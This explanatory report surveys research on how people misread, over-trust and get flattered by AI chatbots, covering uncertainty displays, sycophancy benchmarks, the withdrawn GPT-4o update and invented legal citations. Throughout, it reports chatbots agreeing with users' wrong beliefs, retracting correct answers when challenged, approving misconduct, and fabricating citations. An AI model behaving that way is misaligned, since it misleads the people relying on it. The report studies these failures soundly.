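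A hedge should be more useful if it appears when the model is unsure. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect by reanalysing their second experiment using only the judgements where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved, but their own answers did not, perhaps because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't give them a better one.

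More detailed displays of uncertainty have had mixed results. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions with AI answers. The answers showed no uncertainty, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of reasoning, or highlighting on uncertain words. No display made people's own answers more accurate, and highlighting raised their agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. With scores for each step, people searched the web less and followed the answer's links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% when they saw no uncertainty. The researchers suggest that people may have used these scores to judge reliability for themselves, but a display that discourages checking is a poor safeguard when the scores are overconfident, as they often are.

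People can misread a confidence percentage meant as a warning. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users, who disagreed about what the percentage meant. Some took it as the chance the answer was right and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One took high confidence to mean the system had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again. In a separate experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and sources had small effects on how people saw the chatbot, but these effects disappeared once people learned whether its answer was correct.

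Links to sources have a similar weakness. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which access to sources helped people spot wrong answers, and other research in which citations increased trust even when they did little to support the answer. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study assumed an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it.

A more promising change is for the system to describe exactly what it has done. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this with an AI that had to pick the puzzle piece a person had described and often picked the wrong one. The researchers showed 210 people recorded exchanges and asked whether they would accept each move. With the AI's original messages, people accepted 78% of wrong moves and 79% of correct ones, so the messages didn't help them tell the two apart. When the message described the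 piece the AI had actually picked, acceptance of wrong moves fell to 57%, while acceptance of correct ones stayed at 79%.

Adding hedges to some of the wrong moves reduced their acceptance further, to 36%, but the researchers chose where to put the hedges using the correct answers, which a real system would not have. When the researchers placed hedges based on the model's uncertainty instead, people accepted 50% of wrong moves but only 60% of correct ones. The description worked without an estimate of uncertainty because it let people compare what they had asked for with what they got.

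Advice is less clear-cut than a puzzle, but the same approach could help when an answer addresses a different question. In a reply about charcoal, the AI could state that it is comparing visible smoke and not addressing indoor use. In role-play, it could remind the user that the spy is a character when the user mentions a real van.

Osler doubts that design can help much when the misreading concerns the user's own life. Better fact-checking and less sycophancy might reduce the problem, but a chatbot cannot verify most of what people tell it about their families. In the University of Exeter's *Generative AI does not just hallucinate at us*, Osler worries that such systems can't know when to push back. Companies may also be reluctant to make them less agreeable. Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows* reports that after users objected to a less sycophantic ChatGPT in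 August 2025, OpenAI promised to make it "warmer and friendlier". Still, a chatbot that can't check whether the Swiss inheritance exists can tell the user that it has only their word for it.

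## Why a sycophantic model's agreement is weak evidence

A sycophantic chatbot approves of bad plans almost as readily as good ones, so its approval is weak evidence that a plan is good. A user who doesn't allow for this will be too confident in the plan, even if they understand exactly what the chatbot said.

### Forms of sycophancy

The simplest form of sycophancy is agreeing with the user's opinion. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five AI assistants factual questions, sometimes adding that the user had an answer in mind but was "really not sure". Suggesting a wrong answer reduced accuracy by up to 27%.

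A model can also back down when challenged. When the same researchers responded to answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites later work in which ten models changed 46% of their answers when asked only "are you sure?" Some of those changes may have corrected wrong answers.

A third form of sycophancy is praise for the user's work. The assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested gave the same poem, argument or maths solution more positive feedback when the user said they had written it or liked it, and more negative feedback when the user said they disliked it.

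The last form, approving of the user's conduct, is harder to measure because personal questions often have no agreed answer. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) describes three signs of it that researchers look for: the reply validates the user's feelings and views, avoids giving clear guidance, or adopts the user's framing without questioning it. Claude did something like the third when it accepted the story of the inheritance in a Swiss vault.

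### What agreement is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which agreement should change a belief:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(agrees | right) / P(agrees | wrong)

The prior odds are the odds that the user is right before the model answers, and the posterior odds are the odds after it agrees. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the model agrees if the user is right, divided by the probability that it agrees if the user is wrong. When this ratio is 1, the model's agreement is no evidence that the user is right.

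Suppose a plan has a 5% chance of being sound, and the model agrees with 95% of sound plans and 80% of unsound ones. Out of 2,000 such plans, it would agree with 95 of the 100 sound ones and 1,520 of the 1,900 unsound ones. Only about 6% of the plans it agreed with would be sound, so its agreement would raise the chance that a plan is sound by roughly one percentage point.

Now suppose the user believes that the model agrees with just 10% of unsound plans, as a careful human expert might. The user would then expect it to approve 190 unsound plans, not 1,520, and would estimate the chance that this one is sound at about 33%. The gap between that estimate and the true chance widens if the user asks three times and counts each agreement as separate evidence.

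| | Unsound plans approved | Likelihood ratio | Chance after one agreement | Chance after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the user believes | 10% | 9.5 | 33% | 98% |
| What is true | 80% | 1.19 | 6% | 8% |

Even 8% may be too high. Three answers from one model are unlikely to be independent, because whatever led it to approve the first time will probably lead it to approve again. If the first agreement guaranteed the later ones, the chance would stay at 6%.

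An objection from the same model would be stronger evidence than its agreement. The model objects to 5% of sound plans and 20% of unsound ones, so an objection is four times as likely if the plan is unsound. An objection therefore lowers the chance that the plan is sound from 5% to about 1.3%.

In this example, the user correctly understands what "Your plan is sound" means but overestimates the likelihood ratio. Nearly every plan would receive that reply, but the user treats it as one that few bad plans would receive.

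### How training rewards agreement

The usual explanation of sycophancy starts with human ratings of a chatbot's answers. Developers use many of these ratings to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people will like. They then continue training the chatbot using the preference model's scores in place of human choices. If the raters favoured agreement even slightly, the preference model will score agreement higher and the chatbot will produce more of it.

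Sharma and colleagues looked for this bias in about 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and tested which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although each feature alone changed an answer's probability of being chosen by at most about 6%. People also tended to prefer the more truthful answer.

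They also tested the preference model used to train Claude 2 on answers to users who had stated a misconception. The model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a brief correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, so they probably couldn't tell which answer was true. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so they weren't choosing answers to have their own views confirmed.

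Newer work suggests that ratings are only part of the cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each of three training stages: text prediction, example answers, and preferences. After the second stage, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after the third. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

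Even the models trained only to predict text sided with the user's stated opinion more than 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random between the two options. One possible reason, according to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), is that a model trained to produce probable continuations may favour text consistent with what the user has just said.

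*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) also found only a weak bias toward agreement in human ratings. In three large collections of ratings, raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common result. The margin was often largest where the user was right. But the paper points out that a model rewarded for agreeing with correct users may still learn to associate agreement in general with reward.

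None of this rules out human ratings as a contributor to sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues had already noted that sycophancy was present before Claude 2's reinforcement learning began, and argued that training with a preference model that strongly penalised it should have removed it. The example answers in the second stage can also come from existing models, so they may pass on habits those models learned from ratings. Yang and colleagues tested models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and nobody outside the large companies can repeat their test on a commercial chatbot.

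### The GPT-4o update

An update that OpenAI released and then withdrew in April 2025 shows how ratings can make a commercial model more sycophantic. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

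The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including better use of memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update because users had responded well. Measuring user satisfaction is a poor way to detect sycophancy, because a sycophantic model tends to please its users.

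Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against OpenAI's own model specification, which has a section on avoiding sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when user trials go well.

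### How often models agree

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, 2026) found that, across 11 models, AI approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts whose writer the community had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

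The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one case in which somebody hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

The 51% figure limits how strong the evidence from such approval can be. Suppose the Reddit verdicts are correct and a typical model also sides with every writer who is in the right. The likelihood ratio is then 1 divided by 0.51, or about 2. If a person had a 50% chance of being in the right, the model's approval would raise it to 66% at most.

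Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones differ widely. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures how far the confidence a model expresses in a factual claim follows the user's apparent confidence. Its prompts cover 349 claims and range in attitude from sceptical to convinced, without adding new evidence. A score of 0 means the user's attitude makes no difference, and a score of 20 means the model's expressed belief moves a fifth as far as the user's, measured in log-odds.

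| Flagship model, August 2026 | Score when the user asks | Score when the user gives a task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

Suppose two models would each sound 50% confident in a claim when answering a neutral user. If the user seems 95% sure of the claim, a model with a score of 28 would sound about 70% confident, and one with a score of 70 would sound about 89% confident. The exact scores depend on which AI models judge the answers, but the ranking changed little when Botas and colleagues replaced the judges.

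All 18 models that Botas and colleagues tested scored higher on sycophancy when the user gave them a task. In one example, a doctor states that a patient's symptoms clearly show no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge. A model that writes the report without comment has accepted the doctor's premise, and the doctor may see the report as a second opinion. The researchers counted only tasks where the truth of the premise clearly mattered, so writing talking points for a school debate would not count against a model.

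A model's average sycophancy score can understate how much users sway it on questions it answers inconsistently. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compared cases that a model always answered the same way with cases where its answers were split. Across ten models, a user's fairly confident opinion shifted answers 39.7 percentage points more on the split cases. Claude Opus 5's answers didn't shift on either kind, while Claude Sonnet 5's shifted by 17.5 points even on cases it otherwise answered consistently. People are more likely to want a second opinion when a question is hard to settle, which is also when their own view most influences the answers of most of these models.

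Models are more sycophantic when they have information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question and found that inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. A chatbot that stores information about its users may therefore be a worse source of independent confirmation than one that doesn't.

### What agreement does to users

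Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot instructed either to approve or to disapprove of their behaviour. Those who got approval rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. In the other two experiments, people read a single reply about an imagined conflict, and the effects were larger. People also trusted the approving version more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

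Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its effect on their judgement. The effect was stronger among people who saw the adviser as objective, and many participants described the approving chatbot as "fair" or "honest". These people assumed that the chatbot's approval had a high likelihood ratio, although it would have approved of anyone.

The experiments can't show whether the approving chatbot left people worse off than no adviser at all, because they compared a chatbot that always approved with one that always disapproved. According to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the disapproving chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

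In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants a selection from 30 tasks, such as dividing money, choosing investments and forecasting share prices. Participants said which way they were leaning, then some talked to a chatbot before deciding, while others had no AI. The chatbot was measurably sycophantic and offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet on average it moved people away from their first inclination by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the opposite.

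This is probably because even a chatbot that favours the user's side may mention a consideration the user had missed. On tasks with a right answer, the chatbot made people slightly more accurate. Sycophancy still had a drawback, because a version instructed to be more sycophantic did less to move people away from their leanings. Participants also found that version less useful and less enjoyable, which suggests that users don't always want more flattery.

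These results make it hard to claim that sycophantic advice usually misleads people. They are less reassuring about people already attached to a plan, because Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had only just heard about each task when they stated a leaning. An average over short, low-stakes decisions is also weak evidence about rare cases in which a person ignores the reasons and remembers only the approval.

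Batista and Griffiths studied what happens when a chatbot selects its reasons to suit the user. Their argument applies even to people who reason perfectly. Suppose a user is trying to find a rule and tells the chatbot a first guess. A neutral chatbot would give examples drawn from the true rule, and with enough of them the user would find it. A sycophantic one gives examples that fit the guess, and if the user believes they came from the true rule, each one makes the guess look more likely. Averaged over many users, the share who believe each possible rule doesn't change, but each person becomes surer of their own guess.

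To test this, they gave 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the rule behind the sequence. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. A participant who guessed "increasing by two" might then see 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the true rule, or 2, 8, 14, which fits only the true rule. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it.

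| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Examples against the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Examples supporting the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, no instructions on examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot were about a fifth as likely to find the rule as those who saw random examples, and they became more confident. The evidence that confirming examples in particular prevent discovery is weaker, because the difference between discovery rates of 8.4% and 14.1% was not statistically significant, but the effect on confidence was much clearer.

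The ordinary chatbot may have offered matching examples without trying to please anyone. Batista and Griffiths suggest that it could have interpreted a stated guess as a request to check that guess. Whatever the reason, an example picked to match a guess will match it whether or not the guess is the true rule, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. A sequence drawn at random from all even numbers would rarely increase by two each time, so a user who thinks 8, 10, 12 was drawn at random will take it as strong support for the guess that the numbers increase by two.

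### Sycophantic answers and misread answers

If GPT-4o calls a user's behaviour commendable and the user feels vindicated, they have understood the reply, and the model has actually encouraged them. A case clearly counts as pseudo-active involvement only when the user misreads a neutral answer as validation.

The user who received praise falls outside the definition, which asks whether the output endorsed the act. It did, even though the endorsement was nearly worthless as evidence. One could reasonably argue for a broader category, because the user mistook the approval for good evidence, and if validation means confirmation that a plan is sound, the output did not validate the plan. But that category would also include everyone who ever trusted bad advice, from a chatbot or from anybody else.

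The rule-finding experiment is closer to a misreading, because the user drew the wrong conclusion from a true example. The sequence 8, 10, 12 does fit the rule, and the user could take it as proof of their guess without the chatbot claiming that it was. However, nobody in the experiment acted on the mistake or came to harm.

Replies that neither approve nor disapprove are harder to classify. Cheng and colleagues left a neutral chatbot out of their experiments because, in practice, people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. That is good evidence that the misreading happens. But if most attentive readers find approval in a reply, the reply may actually imply it, in which case they haven't misread it. The preprint's automatic labels agreed well with human judgements on explicit approval and disapproval, but they were unreliable at separating implicit approval from neutrality.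 Many cases near that line will stay in dispute until researchers can draw it consistently.

### Reducing sycophancy

A better preference model reduces sycophancy but doesn't eliminate it. Sharma and colleagues had a model try to write 4,096 sycophantic answers to each misconception, then used a preference model to choose the best. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers chosen by Claude 2's preference model were sycophantic. An ideal preference model that always favored truthful answers still chose sycophantic ones about 25% of the time, presumably because some sets contained no truthful answer. A simpler change, showing Claude 2's preference model a request for truthful answers before each conversation, also reduced sycophancy, but by much less than the ideal model did.

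Preference training can lower sycophancy when the data are suitable. Yang and colleagues tested it on three models, measuring how often each abandoned a correct answer when challenged. The rate fell from 53.4% to 48.0% in one model and from 50.9% to 45.1% in another, but rose from 60.5% to 63.8% in the third. They argue that developers should also screen the example answers used earlier in training, since most of the sycophancy is present before preference training begins.

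Some developers now use an AI judge to score answers during training, and the wording of the judge's instructions also affects sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using judges instructed to emphasise values such as supportiveness and empathy, or to play them down. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher with the judges that emphasised those values. They also recommend rebalancing human ratings so that training doesn't reward agreement when users most need correction.

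Anthropic reports that sycophancy is "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, have increased slightly. A model that objects too often can be as uninformative as one that agrees too often. Suppose training halves how often the model in the earlier example approves of plans, to 47.5% of sound ones and 40% of unsound ones. The likelihood ratio is still 1.19, so the model's agreement is no more informative than before, and it now rejects more than half of all sound plans.

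Common tests can reward this kind of over-correction. *FIGS* (2026) points out that a benchmark that counts warmth as a sign of sycophancy will give its best scores to a cold model, even where warmth was appropriate. In 9 of 40 answers that another benchmark flagged as sycophantic, the model had rightly corrected itself. Botas and colleagues acknowledge that a model with rigid beliefs could do well on their test while ignoring good new evidence.

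A useful remedy would make models agree less often with unsound plans without reducing their agreement with sound ones, and some current models come close to this in individual cases. Botas and colleagues asked two models to write a sign that included an exaggerated health statistic. Grok 4.6 repeated and endorsed the number, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign but corrected it.

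## Over-trust: following the machine when it is wrong

Someone who misreads a chatbot's answer, or believes its flattery, can still avoid harm by checking before they act. Over-trust makes them less likely to check. It can also cause harm by itself, when a person correctly understands an output that is wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists over-trusted suggestions that left almost nothing to interpret and did not flatter them. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.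 For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

### Two ways to get it wrong

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines over-reliance as behaviour, such as accepting an incorrect output or handing over a decision that one should have kept. This section uses "over-trust" to mean the same thing, because most experiments can measure behaviour rather than attitudes.

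Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes as commission and omission. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The office worker who sent an accusing letter because the chatbot had raised no objection made an error of omission.

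Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers look at two rates, the share of wrong advice that people follow and the share of right advice that they reject. They need both because a person who ignored all advice would have a perfect score on the first.

Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. A good decision is one that follows right advice or rejects wrong advice.

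| User | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 10 of 10 (100%) | 0 of 90 (0%) | 90 |
| Checks selectively | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 90 (10%) | 89 |
| Distrusts the system | 1 of 10 (10%) | 45 of 90 (50%) | 54 |

The first two users make almost the same number of good decisions, but one acts on all ten of the system's mistakes and the other on two.

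### Experiments with wrong advice

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured both rates using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the solver must find the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind first, but the answer is five cents.

In the first of three experiments, 359 people tried seven such puzzles. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, with a short explanation each time. Those with access consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they rejected correct advice 7.3% of the time and followed wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

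The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have reached the tempting answer without help. Accuracy is a better measure of that influence. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answers were correct and 31.5% right when they were wrong. Both figures include puzzles on which people never consulted it. Access also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

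Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of using the AI to support one's own reasoning. The results fit that description but don't prove it. Someone who thinks of ten cents, asks the chatbot and gets the same answer has received confirmation and has not necessarily stopped thinking. That person is arguably closer to pseudo-active involvement than someone who never tried the puzzle, because they already had an answer and took the output as support for it.

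Doctors with training in AI also follow bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. The recommendations were error-free for half the physicians. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

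Other doctors scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. Using the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group used them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

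Those averages include the three cases in which the second group also received good advice. If the whole difference arose in the other three, the errors lowered the second group's results by about 28 points on each. But the trial had no group working without AI, so part of that loss may come from not having good advice rather than from receiving bad advice.

Morey, Rayo and Woods, researchers at Ohio State University, asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten historical intensive-care cases and rate how concerned they were about each patient. Participants saw the patient's data alone, with an AI prediction of the chance of an emergency, with AI notes highlighting relevant data, or with both. They report in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that, compared with working without AI, participants performed 53% to 67% better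 when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

The score measures how well people's concern separated emergencies from other patients. At a fall of 100%, their ratings would no longer separate the two groups, and a larger fall means they were more worried about the patients in less danger. Participants handled some of these cases easily without AI. They had the data in front of them, and the notes sometimes pointed to evidence against the prediction. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo explains that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect the notes had.

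Nearly all the participants were students, and they rated their concern rather than making treatment decisions. The figures also describe the extremes of the AI's performance, so they don't measure how often nurses would see such misleading predictions at work. But they show that a person who can do a task well alone may do it badly when shown a wrong prediction, so it is risky to assume that a competent human will catch the machine's mistakes.

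### From a misreading to an act

Over-trust matters most after a person has formed a belief and before they act on it. The man in the bromide case had three months to look up the effects of eating bromide. His doctors, by contrast, checked their own misleading chloride reading before they treated him.

The two rates would not capture a case like his. If ChatGPT correctly said that bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, an experimenter would record that he followed correct advice, which counts as appropriate reliance, even though he was wrong about what the advice covered. Existing experiments mostly use questions with one clear answer, so they probably miss harm that begins with a correct output.

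Research on over-trust helps to explain why a misreading can go uncorrected. Shaw and Nave's participants became more confident after using the chatbot whether or not it was right, and confident people have less reason to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. Checking whether a chatbot endorsed a plan nearly always takes more work than going ahead.

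### Invented citations in court

Court cases provide the best-documented evidence of over-trust outside the laboratory. A chatbot drafting a legal argument may cite a judgment that does not exist or attribute a made-up quotation to a real one. A lawyer who files an argument citing a nonexistent case has read the output correctly but trusted its explicit, false claim that the case exists.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with such material. The legal technology company Vaquill (2026) reports that the database listed 2,184 cases as of its 10 October 2026 update, 1,492 of them in the United States. In the spring, Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* put the total at just over 1,400 and reported that Charlotin thought growth had levelled off at about 350 to 400 decisions a quarter.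 The later count suggests that growth has not slowed since.

These are only the errors that somebody noticed and a court discussed. They include filings by people without a lawyer. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the list does not track every fake citation or every use of AI in court. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers drafted with AI and then checked properly, so the count can't give a rate of over-trust.

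The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft that a lawyer had written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were either missing from the cited rulings or misrepresented them, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on using AI. The lawyer had clear evidence that the output was unreliable and still used the same system to check it.

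Citations are easy to look up, and lawyers have the skill and a strong professional reason to do it, so their failures can't all come from an inability to judge the output, as a layperson's might. A second reader doesn't always help, even when that reader is a judge, who is supposed to catch this mistake in other people's filings. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a US appeals court took a case away from a Mississippi judge whose order contained a non-existent precedent and invented legislative text, after a clerk had used an AI tool. It also reports that an Oklahoma judge admitted that ChatGPT had supplied two fictitious citations in an order.

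### When deference is sensible

Evidence of over-trust could lead people to worry about the wrong error. Current models answer many questions better than most of the people who ask them, and overruling a correct diagnosis can be fatal. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that a language model working alone scored higher than doctors, whether or not they had its help. Models have improved a great deal since. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which doctors working with AI did no better than the AI alone. The magazine also reports that in roughly three quarters of studies on the subject, people overruled algorithmic advice even after learning that it was more accurate, and that highly trained experts did so most.

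The experiments also make deference look worse than it usually is. The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's study was wrong about half the time, and so were the recommendations in the half of the physician trial that included errors. People who have found a system reliable for months have good reason not to check everything. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice.

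This is a strong argument about most questions, and the earlier table shows where it stops applying. Compared with the user who follows everything, the selective user avoids acting on eight mistakes but rejects nine good recommendations. That is worthwhile if following wrong advice is at least 1.1 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. Now suppose the system improves until 99 of its 100 recommendations are right, while the selective user still follows 20% of wrong advice and rejects 10% of right advice. Checking is then worthwhile only if following wrong advice is more than about 12 times as harmful. It rarely will be for a recipe or a holiday plan, but it easily could be for a plan to stop eating chloride or to discharge a patient, because a day's delay usually does little harm compared with poisoning or a missed emergency.

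People may also check a system less often when it is usually right. Sophie Nightingale, a psychologist at Lancaster University, told Scientific American that users who never find out the truth have no reason to question a tool that seems to work. If a system is right 99 times in a row, its user may have stopped checking by the hundredth. A more accurate system makes fewer errors, but each one is more likely to go unnoticed.

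High average accuracy can also mislead users about how reliable the answer to their own question is. The average is measured on test questions that somebody else wrote, whereas users choose what to ask and how to phrase it. A person with an unusual plan tends to ask an unusual question, leave out facts that seem irrelevant and reveal which answer they want. Each of these makes the conversation less like the test questions. The man who asked about charcoal smoke got a true answer, so even perfect accuracy would not have protected him.

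The machine's errors also do not necessarily occur in the cases that people find hard. The algorithm in the nurse study performed poorly on some patients whom participants had assessed easily on their own. An expert who saves their attention for difficult cases could miss these errors. Morey, Rayo and Woods therefore recommend testing people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly. They also recommend reporting the results for each group separately, because an average can hide a rare severe failure.

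The argument for deferring to a system therefore holds for routine questions with modest stakes, and for serious ones where the system has a good record on closely similar cases. It doesn't hold for a plan that is unusual, hard to reverse and described only by the person who wants to carry it out.

### What reduces over-trust

Most remedies for over-trust make people follow less advice, whether it is right or wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a comparison of remedies presented at CHI 2025, a conference on human-computer interaction, illustrates the problem. In the study, 400 people answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They gave their own answer first, then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was wrong about half the time, and answered again.

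One group saw the ordinary advice. A second saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it, and a third saw the model's uncertain words highlighted. The last group saw only the reasoning and had to work out the final answer themselves. The table gives the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| Form of advice | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected |
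|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 56% | 34% |
| With a disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Reasoning without the final answer | 37% | 42% |

The versions that used highlighting or withheld the answer cut over-trust most. People who saw them also seemed to reject more good advice, but that increase could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice. With the jars, no version improved that balance. People who had to finish the calculation themselves ignored good advice 33% of the time, compared with 9% for people who saw the ordinary version, perhaps because the calculation seemed like too much trouble.

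None of the three changes significantly improved the accuracy of people's final answers. The researchers point out that the disclaimer's success may not last, because people learn to ignore a warning that appears every time. Lawyers still file invented citations even though chatbots have carried small notices about mistakes for years.

Everyone in that experiment answered before seeing the advice, which is a common remedy for over-trust. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. They began in fields such as medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which asking people to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong significantly reduced over-trust. People found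 the most effective designs the most frustrating, so companies have little commercial reason to adopt them. *Who Does What?* (2026) adds that some studies have found that forcing functions make automation bias worse, and mentions doctors who grow tired of alerts.

Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's suggestion is likely to help a radiologist more than somebody seeking validation, because it makes the radiologist look at the scan first. A person with a plan already has a judgement, and writing it into the chat may make a sycophantic model more likely to agree. Asking what would show the plan to be a mistake seems more useful here, although these studies did not test that on people's own plans.

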